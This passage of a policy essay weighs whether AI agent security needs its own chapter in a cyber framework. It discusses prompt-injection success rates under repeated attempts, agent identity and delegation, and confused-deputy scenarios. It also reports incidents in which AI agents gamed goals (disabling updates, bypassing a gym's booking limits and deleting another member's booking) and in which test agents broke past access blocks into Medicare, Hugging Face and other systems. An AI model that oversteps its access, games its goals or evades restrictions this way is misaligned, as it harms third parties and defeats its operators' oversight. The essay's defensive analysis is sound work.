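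Those models date from 2025, and newer ones resist the same attacks much better. Fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks carried over from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models. However, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that persistent attackers can still succeed. The Google DeepMind team used AI models as the attackers, in 100 scenarios with up to 320 tries at each. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in 87 scenarios through the first 150 tries but in only 66 through all 320. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted in only one scenario.

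Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models, so the commercial product would be harder to break. The planted instructions were also harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading during a tutoring booking. A model might obey such an instruction and still refuse to delete a database. The result also depended on the attacker's model, which is a greater concern for anyone writing a security standard. Weaker Gemini models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 tries. A test result can therefore go out of date when attackers get a better model, even if the agent hasn't changed.

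### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

A success rate of 1 per cent per attempt is a serious risk if an attacker can try a hundred times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent, the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. At 0.5 per cent, the lowest rate in the competition, the chance over 100 attempts is 39 per cent.

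Treating attempts as independent is a simplification. Wording that has failed once will probably fail again, and some tasks give an attacker little to work with. In the competition, contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 each. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Uneven effort across scenarios accounts for part of the difference, but the successes clearly clustered in the weaker scenarios.

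Learning has the opposite effect. Google's strongest attacker broke 13 scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon in its first 150 tries. At a constant rate it would have broken about 26 by the end, but it broke 34 because it used what earlier tries had revealed. The rise was steeper in an older and larger competition, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes and which covered 22 models and about 1.8 million attempts. A single query produced between 20 and 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours in a test subset, depending on the model, and ten queries produced close to 100 per cent for most models.

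The formula shows how quickly a small risk can grow, but it can't predict how a particular agent will fare. Outside a laboratory, repeated attempts are often easy, since anyone can send a hundred emails to a public inbox, or one email to each of a hundred companies that use the same agent. Real attackers get less feedback than contestants, however, and their failed attempts can expose them. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed.

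### Filters and permissions

Filters still make attacks less likely to succeed. In the email-agent challenge behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), detectors blocked many attacks that had already got the agent to call its send-email tool. Suppose a filter catches nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise work, reducing the success rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds falls from 63 per cent to just under 10. However, an attacker who can make a thousand attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

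Repetition doesn't help an attacker get around a missing permission. If the phone company's refund agent has no tool for exporting the customer database, a thousand attempts to make it do so will all fail. The $100 limit on refunds is a weaker protection, because an attacker who succeeds fifty times could collect $5,000. The company would also want a limit on the daily total, which the harness can enforce without relying on the model.

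Some experimental evidence supports putting the main defence outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, the attackers were trying to extract secrets from the model's instructions, and code can recognise a known secret far more easily than it can recognise a harmful action by an agent, such as an unjustified refund.

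*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a closer test for agents, using Progent, a defence that works from outside the model. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time on average, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. The experimenters warn that they used one hand-made attack on one weak model, so the low figure may reflect the attack as much as the defence.

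David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the refund agent had read a customer's ticket, it could do only what she could do, such as look at her own bill. Ordinary code or an employee would have to decide on the refund. This would be safe, but it would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

Most organisations will probably settle for something looser, which lets an attacker aim for actions the agent is permitted to take. The competition's organisers chose harmful actions of this kind. An email assistant needs to be able to mark messages as read, so sensible limits on its permissions would not have protected the contract deadline. The false pump setting in the water utility's ticket would also get through, because proposing settings is the maintenance agent's job.

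### Whose authority an agent uses

Horlyck's other reason concerns how a system identifies who is making a request. Suppose an employee tells an agent to arrange a work trip. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent her password. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in NIST's *Back to the Future* that this has quickly become common. As with the finance officer's agent, the logs then don't distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

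A better arrangement gives the agent its own identity and limited authority to act for the user. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, the user approves a request and a server issues the agent a token, which can specify what the agent may do and when the permission ends.

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Developers often give an agent a long-lived one, or a fixed key to an entire service, because that is the fastest way to get a prototype running. NIST warns that people leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key might still work years after the agent has finished a task that took a few minutes. A short expiry reduces the danger, as does a newer type of token that works only with a cryptographic key held by the agent.

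Sub-agents make delegation harder. The travel agent might create one sub-agent to buy a flight and another to move meetings. The flight sub-agent needs permission to spend perhaps $800 but doesn't need access to the calendar. If the parent hands over its own token, both sub-agents can do everything the parent can. Each handover should pass on less authority, and the record should show the whole chain from the employee to the program that spent the money. According to NIST, specifications that would carry this information along the chain are still in development.

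In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, listing agents in a register and refusing access to unlisted agents. They also recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges, or from delegating without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. An organisation could do most of this with its existing identity tools, although a register is difficult to keep current when agents are constantly creating other agents.

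### The procurement agent and the patching agent

Even an agent with a genuine identity and valid credentials can serve the wrong person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two hypothetical examples of such agents, which are known as confused deputies.

In one scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and deal with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, without setting off an alert. An investigator reading the logs would see only a trusted account doing its normal work, because the agent did approve the payments and had permission to do so.

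In the other example, an agent installs security patches and can write to files across the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that the insider should not have been able to delete.

Conventional security can deal with the patching agent fairly well. The harness could check the insider's rights, instead of the agent's, before carrying out a deletion. The guidance also advises organisations to keep agents from writing to logs and to hold any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it. An administrator could have applied the same rules to a patching script.

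The procurement agent is a harder case because it isn't obvious whose rights the harness should check. A payment might result from a finance department instruction, a vendor's email and the compromised tool's output, which the model read together. The harness may have a record of which employee started the job, but the sentence that caused the payment came from somewhere else. Identity systems authenticate people and programs when they connect, but they don't normally authenticate the separate paragraphs in a model's input. Good identity management would still make the theft smaller and easier to trace, but it wouldn't identify which paragraph the agent should distrust.

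### NIST's concept paper on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The NCCoE, a part of NIST, builds example systems from commercial products and documents how it built them. The candidate standards include OAuth; OpenID Connect, which handles logins; SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity; and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems. All four are general standards. The only candidate made for AI, the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools, relies on OAuth.

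The proposed scope is narrow. It covers agents that an organisation runs for office work, security or software development, where it can see both the agent and the systems the agent uses. The initial project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help a bank decide how to handle an unknown agent that visits its website and claims to act for a customer.

The paper's questions for the public are a good guide to what the existing standards don't settle. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. They ask how an agent might convey the intent behind an action, and how to record that intent so that nobody can tamper with it. Another question is how an access system can work out whether a user may see an answer that an agent has drawn from several sources, when the answer is more sensitive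 than any of them. They also ask which controls can limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds, and they propose tracking where prompts and data came from, so that their source can affect what the agent may do.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk in November. In one response, the Better Identity Coalition argued that any discussion of agent security should start with identity, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports. NIST has since published a summary of the comments. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments and says that feedback will now be reviewed as it arrives, with no fixed deadline.

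### The objection from service accounts

An identity specialist might object that agents raise no new problems. Organisations have long had service accounts, which programs use to log in to other systems. Many of these accounts have more access than they need and passwords that nobody changes, and some were set up by employees who left years ago. Frameworks dealt with service accounts under their ordinary access rules and could do the same with agents. Fisher and Galluzzo concede much of this. They describe many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity management for decades, and most of the remedies they propose are existing standards.

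They reply that agents make the old problems worse. Agents work faster than people and at greater scale. They try several routes to a goal, and may use unexpected tools or forgotten credentials to gain more access. Speed and scale seem like reasons to apply the old rules more strictly.

The unpredictability of an agent's access needs is a better argument for separate treatment. An administrator can watch a payroll program for a few months and remove every permission it doesn't use. An agent that needed eleven tools in June may legitimately need a twelfth in July for a new request. Its owner therefore has to grant access task by task instead of setting the account's permissions once. NIST points to OAuth extensions that allow more detailed and temporary grants, so this is difficult but possible with existing methods.

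Prompt injection also distinguishes agents from conventional software, and it has little to do with identity management. An attacker who wants to misuse a payroll program has to steal its credentials or find a flaw in it, but an agent with secure credentials and no software bugs can still follow instructions in a stranger's email. Without prompt injection, the identity problem looks much more like a demanding version of the service account problem, which a framework could handle with a few additional controls under access management.

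### What existing measures leave uncovered

Five familiar measures apply to both of Horlyck's reasons. In the table, "segmentation" means dividing a network so that a program in one part can't freely reach the others.

| Existing measure | Against prompt injection | For agent identity | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what a planted instruction can achieve | Lets an agent have less access than its user | Harmful use of permissions that the task requires |
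| Segmentation | Keeps a hijacked agent away from unrelated systems | Limits where a stolen credential works | False information that passes through an approved connection |
| Short-lived credentials | Do little, since the agent's token is valid during the attack | Make a stolen token useless sooner | Misuse before expiry, and sub-agents that inherit too much |
| Logging | Can reveal failed attempts | Separates the agent's actions from its user's, if it has its own identity | Which piece of text led to an action |
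| Approval of high-impact actions | Gives a human a chance to stop the attack | Connects the action to a named person | Habitual approval, and harm through many small actions |

Organisations are more likely to overuse approval than any other measure. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals with a stolen password send login prompts to its owner's phone until she taps "approve" to make them stop. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks permission for every step can train its user to approve requests just to make them stop. Approval works better when it is limited to a few actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The joint guidance says that designers or operators should choose those actions, since an agent that makes the choice itself could skip asking for approval.

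The remaining gaps mostly concern how agents handle text. An organisation needs to know where each part of a model's input came from, reduce the agent's permissions when it reads something from an untrusted source, and pass less authority to each sub-agent. The joint guidance already includes similar advice, such as recording what an agent retrieved and considering how far to trust each data source, but it is scattered through a long, unranked list. A framework could turn this advice into a few controls that an assessor can check.

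An assessor should test those controls on the harness, because tests on the model can be misleading. If she plants a harmless instruction in a hundred tickets, an agent that follows such instructions 3 per cent of the time will still ignore all of them in about one test in twenty, and a determined attacker can make far more than a hundred attempts. She would learn more by bypassing the model and sending the harness a forbidden request directly, such as a $5,000 refund based on a customer's ticket. The harness should refuse it every time.

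## Harm by an agent when no one is attacking it

Prompt injection and stolen credentials both require an attacker. An agent can also cause a security incident when its permissions are in order and nobody has tampered with anything it reads. This is misaligned behaviour, meaning that an AI system departs from what its developer or user intended without an attacker causing it to. It wasn't one of Horlyck's reasons for a possible chapter on agents, but a series of incidents that became public from July onwards has made it a possible third reason.

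### An agent that switches off updates

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. Security updates often need a reboot, which counts as downtime, so the agent might disable the updates. They call this specification gaming, in which an agent meets its goal as written but defeats the purpose behind it.

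Suppose updates take a server offline for ten minutes a month. Disabling them raises its uptime from 99.98 per cent to 100. For months, the only visible effect is a slightly better number in a report. Then an attacker gets in through a flaw that one of the missing updates would have fixed, and the incident looks like an ordinary intrusion.

Least privilege would probably prevent this, because an agent that restarts failed services doesn't need to change update settings. The joint guidance also recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules, but somebody has to foresee a loophole to write a rule against it. An agent that can't disable updates might postpone them every night. The organisation would do better to change the goal, for example by counting a server as "up" only if it has every security update more than two weeks old.

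### The gym booking

AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber emergency response team, describes a real case that came to light in August. A technology professional used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model to book a gym class. The agent got past the gym's booking restrictions and reserved places weeks earlier than they were meant to allow. When he asked whether it could improve his position on a waiting list, the agent removed another member's booking and couldn't restore it. It described the removal as part of testing its capabilities.

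The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming in its joint guidance. The waiting list incident also looks like a misunderstanding, since the user asked whether something was possible and the agent did it. A human assistant would probably have noticed the difference, and would have known that the other member's place wasn't the user's to give up.

The harm was tiny and involved only one customer. But the agent was running an errand for an ordinary user, so the case is better evidence about agents in everyday use than the more alarming laboratory cases.

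### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into systems behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the government agency Services Australia. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When the site blocked its access to some of the information, the agent got around the restriction, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the non-public material as aggregate statistics and internal file names. The government said the agent had not accessed anyone's medical data.

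According to Business Standard's *When AI agents go rogue*, OpenAI had instead told the agents to look for weaknesses in systems, which would make the intrusion much less surprising. However, in its own statement, OpenAI describes models looking up answers to questions about Australia and concedes that they "took actions we did not intend".

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing past activity for misaligned behaviour. It notified Services Australia 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia told ASD five days after receiving the email, and the Prime Minister announced the intrusion late in the month. Some of the delay was therefore on the Australian side, and Information Age's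 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra.

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. OpenAI also alerted dozens of institutions, including the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, that its agents might have interacted improperly with their websites. Business Standard reports that the agents were generally looking for public information but in some cases tried to bypass security measures.

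### Hugging Face, Anthropic and the British tests

The review that uncovered the Medicare case followed the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own internal research infrastructure. It attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. Kristen Moore, a scientist at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, told Scimex (2026) that nobody had instructed the models to attack an outside organisation. They were trying to get the solution to the test they were taking. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found more victims than it had first announced, including customer environments on other AI infrastructure services.

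OpenAI says it investigated the intrusion immediately and disclosed it the following day, but it may have been slow to notice it. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report in which sources said the company did not know for a week that its agent had spent days hacking another firm.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during testing, according to a summary by the law firm Sibenco. The models had internet access that nobody had meant to give them.

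The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then found the same problem in its own evaluations. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute examined 122 test runs and found 19 cases, across 10 of the runs, where an agent had acted autonomously in ways that involved real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. OpenAI says the institute's security monitoring detected an unusual data transfer on 28 July. The institute contained the incident within about an hour and published its findings a week later, a much faster response than the 84 days between the Medicare intrusion and OpenAI's email.

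### How far the laboratory cases carry over

Apart from the gym booking, all these cases came from training or testing. OpenAI had removed some safeguards before the Hugging Face incident. In the British tests, agents had access to the open internet and ran without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The UK AI Security Institute says the models are not commercially available in those configurations, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Agents took real-world actions in about 8 per cent of its runs, but a company can't use that figure to estimate the risk from an agent that processes invoices.

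The Medicare case is more relevant to ordinary office use, because an office might ask an agent to look up health statistics, and no one had asked this one to demonstrate hacking skills. However, the model was unreleased, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar research tasks its agents completed without trouble.

Some of the incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of misalignment. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a security exercise run by Irregular, a testing company, in which a fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. The exercise was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. The model did roughly what the testers asked, but it broke into the real site, which it mistook for part of the exercise. The British institute's models had no instruction to stay off the internet either. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI,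 Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies investigating themselves. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of their review. The review covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

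These cases show that capable agents can enter other organisations' systems without an attacker directing them, and that the operator may not notice for weeks, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. A government writing a framework has to decide without knowing that, as it often does with a new technology, but it has little reason yet to rank misalignment above stolen passwords.

### Frameworks that start from an attacker

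Much security planning starts from a list of what attackers do. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue, sorts attackers' techniques by purpose, such as getting into a network or staying there. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) also begins with malicious actors, who use AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits within hours. An organisation that plans only for attackers may overlook the harm that a properly authorised program could do with a badly chosen goal.

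The measures that come out of this planning depend less on there being an attacker than the planning itself does. A monitor that detects when security updates are disabled will raise an alert whether a criminal, an administrator or an agent disabled them. Backups are just as useful after a mistake as after an attack. Working out which harmless-looking actions to watch is harder, and three older disciplines already deal with harm by people or machines that are allowed to be there.

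Insider-threat programmes deal with employees who misuse their access or are careless with it. They separate duties, so that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it, and they limit and log access. These controls also work for agents. Insider programmes also look for warning signs, such as a grievance or money trouble, and rely on the fear of dismissal or prosecution. An agent has no debts or career, so its owner has to rely much more on limiting what it can do.

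Safety engineering is a closer fit for this kind of harm because it does not assume an attacker. The joint guidance recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An engineer using STPA lists the losses to avoid, then maps which parts of a system control which others, what commands each can give and what information comes back. The engineer then asks when giving each command, or failing to give it, would be dangerous.

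For the uptime agent, the method starts with a loss, such as criminals stealing data from the server. The agent controls the server, and the only information it receives back is the server's uptime. Disabling updates is dangerous whenever a security update is waiting, but uptime doesn't show whether one is. The engineer could stop the agent from disabling updates or include missing updates in its measure of success. She could find both remedies without imagining an attacker or knowing much about language models.

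Change control is the third discipline. In a well-run IT department, an administrator who wants to disable updates on a production server has to submit a request, get a colleague's approval and plan how to reverse the change. An agent could go through the same process, but it might propose hundreds of changes a day, so the department would have to review only those that weaken a defence or can't be undone.

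### The organisation that runs the agent

Misalignment is a weaker reason for a separate chapter than prompt injection, because existing practice already covers so much of the problem. Organisations mostly need to apply what they know about insiders, safety and change control to agents. But those disciplines often belong to different teams, and an office security manager may never have heard of STPA. A framework could help by condensing these disciplines into a few controls.

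In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate said organisations "should not assume these systems will always behave as intended". It recommended isolating agents and being able to interrupt them and, where necessary, reverse their actions. An assessor could test all of this on the harness. She could start a harmless job, order the agent to stop halfway through and time how long it takes to stop, then ask staff to restore everything it had changed, which would not be possible for the gym's waiting list.

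ASD's advice to rely on strong model alignment is harder to turn into a control. Developers can train a model against specification gaming, but their customers can't, and few customers could judge whether the training had worked. For this reason, the joint guidance addresses some measures to developers and others to vendors or operators. A chapter for ordinary organisations would have to leave out most of the developers' work or turn it into questions to ask before buying.

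The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has also issued an alert specifically about AI misalignment. *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* combines mitigation advice with guidance on secure AI practices. ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre uses the same alert service for urgent technical problems, such as flaws in Citrix network products.

### The organisation whose systems the agent enters

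The agent was OpenAI's, so Services Australia was in a different position. It faced unauthorised access to a public website, and the defences against that are much the same whatever the visitor's motive. Services Australia could fix the weakness, keep sensitive files off publicly accessible servers and watch for unusual activity. Kwon told the inquiry that the breaches were "not super sophisticated". He had an interest in making them sound minor, but if he was right, ordinary security work might have stopped the agent.

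ASD's advice after the gym booking supports the same conclusion. ASD told organisations that provide online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly, and referred them to its guidance on attackers who use AI. This implies that they should defend against a stranger's misaligned agent as they would against an agent used by a criminal.

Agents do make some weak defences weaker. A website may rely on a rule that its software doesn't enforce, because hardly anyone has the skill or patience to get around it. A gym's booking limit might work this way, but it will be less effective when thousands of customers have agents that keep trying after a refusal. The remedy is still to enforce the rule in the software, which was good practice before agents existed.

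Intent matters more after an intrusion than before it. The Australian taskforce on the Medicare case is considering whether anyone committed a crime, which may depend on what OpenAI's staff knew or intended. OpenAI described the episode as a "new kind of cyber incident" but not a hack or attack, according to HSF Kramer's *September 2026 in Retrospect* (2026). A security team has to find out what the agent read or changed before such questions are settled, just as it would after a deliberate intrusion.

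OpenAI's handling of two other incidents shows that how a company classifies an incident can affect how soon it discloses it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face incident as a traditional security incident and disclosed it quickly. Its agents had also used a German wiki, without authorisation, to store information and coordinate their work. OpenAI treated that as misalignment and discussed it publicly only after Reuters had reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports the company's explanation that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

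A framework could reduce this room for interpretation by defining an incident by its effect. If an agent enters a system without permission, the agent's operator would have to treat this like any other breach and promptly tell the system's owner, regardless of who or what was to blame. This definition could go in the framework's general rules on incident response, and proposals for compulsory reporting would build on it.

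A chapter on agents might be more useful to an organisation that wants to admit outside agents. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, a Gradient Institute study of what happens when an organisation's agents meet those of its customers, suppliers and unknown parties. A bank may want to accept an agent that pays a customer's electricity bill and turn away one that tries every account number in sequence. Ordinary defences deal with the agent trying account numbers, but to accept the other, the bank needs to know whom it represents and what the customer has authorised, which is the gap in NIST's initial identity project.

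The government's binding response to the Medicare incident used an existing instrument. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory Direction to government entities under its Protective Security Policy Framework. A Direction can make agencies strengthen their websites, but neither a Direction nor a chapter in an Australian framework can make an American company contain its tests.

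A chapter could, however, cover an Australian department or bank whose own agent searches someone else's website for a figure. It could require the harness to end the job and notify an employee whenever an outside system denies the agent access. An assessor could test this control in a few minutes by pointing the agent at a page that always denies access.

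## The case for keeping agentic AI inside existing frameworks

One paragraph of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance of May 2026, contains the main official argument against treating agent security as a separate field. Much of the rest of the document can be used to test that argument, and some of it supports the opposite view.

### What the joint guidance contains

The US National Security Agency announced the guidance on 30 April, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, and CISA followed a day later. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes it as the first guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 30-page guidance is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents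 in government, critical infrastructure or industry. It deals mainly with agents built on large language models and covers harm from an agent's own behaviour as well as attacks on it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

| Risk | What can go wrong | One of the recommended measures |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or someone steals its credentials | Issue credentials for powerful actions only at the moment of use |
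| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions once, at start-up | Check authorisation at every request |
| Behaviour | An agent finds a shortcut that defeats its purpose, or behaves better under test than in use | Test for loopholes before deployment |
| Structural | A fault in one agent or tool spreads to others | Separate agents by function and control each handoff |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which component caused an action | Keep a unified log of exchanges between agents |

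Structural risk is probably the least familiar of these. In the agencies' scenario, several agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks for each other. A small flaw makes them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some begin to fabricate outputs, which others treat as true. One then picks a malicious tool, whose output contains instructions that compromise a neighbouring agent, and sensitive data leaks. The agencies also warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so they recommend a standard format for tool descriptions that excludes persuasive language.

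Most of the recommendations for operators are about giving an agent freedom gradually. An organisation should begin with narrow access, extend it in stages and be ready to withdraw it. When the agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask a human. In the final part, the agencies ask researchers and security practitioners for shared threat intelligence and better tests.

Appendix A lists 18 things an organisation should have in place before it adopts agents, including strong authentication, short-lived credentials, supply chain checks and a tested incident response plan. Only one, designing systems so that people can detect signs of deception, would look out of place in a guide to ordinary software. The list is good evidence for the agencies' argument because it shows how much of an agent's security depends on work the organisation should have done anyway.

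### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the edition that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued in July, keeps this restriction. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

The guidance doesn't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". On a strict reading, the phone company's refund agent is neither, because it reads personal data and pays out money. An email assistant wouldn't qualify either. But the conclusion says to *begin* with low-risk tasks, which is how TechInformed understood the advice, and one recommendation is for several agents and a human to approve high-stakes actions. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would not need that recommendation. The agencies may have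 wanted to set a strict rule and still help the organisations that were going to ignore it. They note in their opening sentence that agents are already used in critical infrastructure and defence.

The restriction is hard to reconcile with the case for existing frameworks. No security agency tells companies to keep their payroll software away from sensitive data. If existing frameworks could make an agent as safe as payroll software, agents wouldn't need the restriction either. The agencies could reply that caution about an immature technology is an ordinary risk decision, and that they expect standards to catch up. That's reasonable, but it makes their case an argument about how agents should eventually be secured, which is less help to an organisation that wants to run a refund agent this year.

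### The argument and its premises

The agencies' argument is roughly that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT systems, because they also run on software and hardware and communicate over networks. They also hold that the distinction between AI risks and other risks disappears as organisations build AI into more of their work. In their view, proven principles such as defence in depth and access management therefore still apply, and a single framework gives an organisation consistent governance and a complete view of its risks.

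AI systems are IT systems, but that doesn't rule out treating them separately. A pump controller also runs software and communicates over a network, and ASD gave operational technology its own chapter. The description also fits some parts of an agent better than others. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, finds that conventional controls suit an agent's tools and the environment it runs in, where general standards such as NIST's SP 800-53 remain relevant. However, the model and the harness can fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security was not designed to handle.

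The phrase "many of the same threats" allows for new ones too. *Inside the New Joint Cyber Agency Guidance on Agentic AI*, by Juan Carlos Munera, a security practitioner who supports the agencies' approach, reviews their five risk categories. Munera calls the privilege risks old identity problems "just dressed up" and says none of the design risks is unique to AI, but he considers the behaviour risks genuinely new. Memory poisoning may also be new. For example, a customer could write in a ticket that she is a company tester whose refunds need no checks, and the refund agent could save this as a note. The agent might then act on that note months after the company closes the ticket.

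The agencies concede that existing frameworks may miss some attacks unique to agents. But the two frameworks they name, MITRE ATLAS and a top-ten list of language model risks from OWASP, a software security group, are both about AI. The admission therefore shows that a separate list for AI can also have gaps, and that it can fall behind within a year or two. Token Security, a vendor, overstates the admission when it declares in *CISA Releases Guidance to Help Organizations Secure Agentic AI* that "the framework era is over".

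The claim that AI and other risks are merging is the weakest premise. The agencies themselves tell organisations to strengthen both established controls and "AI-specific security practices", which requires telling the two apart. Investigators need the distinction too. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, the cause might be an outdated permission or a misread invoice, and each needs a different fix. The premise still counts against a chapter, because as more products include agents, a chapter that applies wherever there is an agent will cover more and more of an organisation's software, until it adds little to the general rules.

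### Do proven principles carry over?

Security researchers strongly support this premise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from institutions including Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats third-party programs, and using software outside the model to enforce limits on it. The principles behind this approach are decades old, and the researchers argue that applying them could have prevented the eleven real attacks they examined. Kim et al. (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe agents as hybrids of language models and traditional software, and think agents' autonomy makes the old principles more necessary.

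The principles, especially least privilege, are harder to apply because an agent's access needs change with its tasks. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, for a language model "there is no program" for which to write an access policy. A person or software has to turn a request such as "sort out my travel" into a precise list of permissions, and researchers haven't found a reliable way to do it.

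*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) raises the further objection that even a correct list of permissions may hide a risk. An agent with no access to salary records might have the authority to approve another agent's access to them. It might also influence an agent that already has access, by sending it work. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time could pass every item and miss both routes. But human managers also approve access, and a good reviewer already looks at who can approve what. Influence between agents is probably harder to review, because it may not appear in any permission.

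Many proposed solutions keep the existing principle but change how it is applied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent, with fresh authorisation for anything outside it. This is somewhat less convenient. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day, which loses much of its appeal if somebody has to renew its access daily. The principle still holds, but an assessor has to check different things to find out whether an organisation applies it to agents.

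The premise about consistent governance has a similar problem, because the agencies acknowledge that governance designed for humans doesn't always work for agents. An annual review of access rights, for example, suits a workforce that changes slowly. But an agent can create a sub-agent, give it access and shut it down within ten minutes, so a company that gave staff and agents the same annual review would be consistent but learn almost nothing about its agents. An organisation should be consistent about who owns the risk and how it weighs that risk against others. A framework can provide this consistency and still have different rules for agents.

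### A discipline and a chapter

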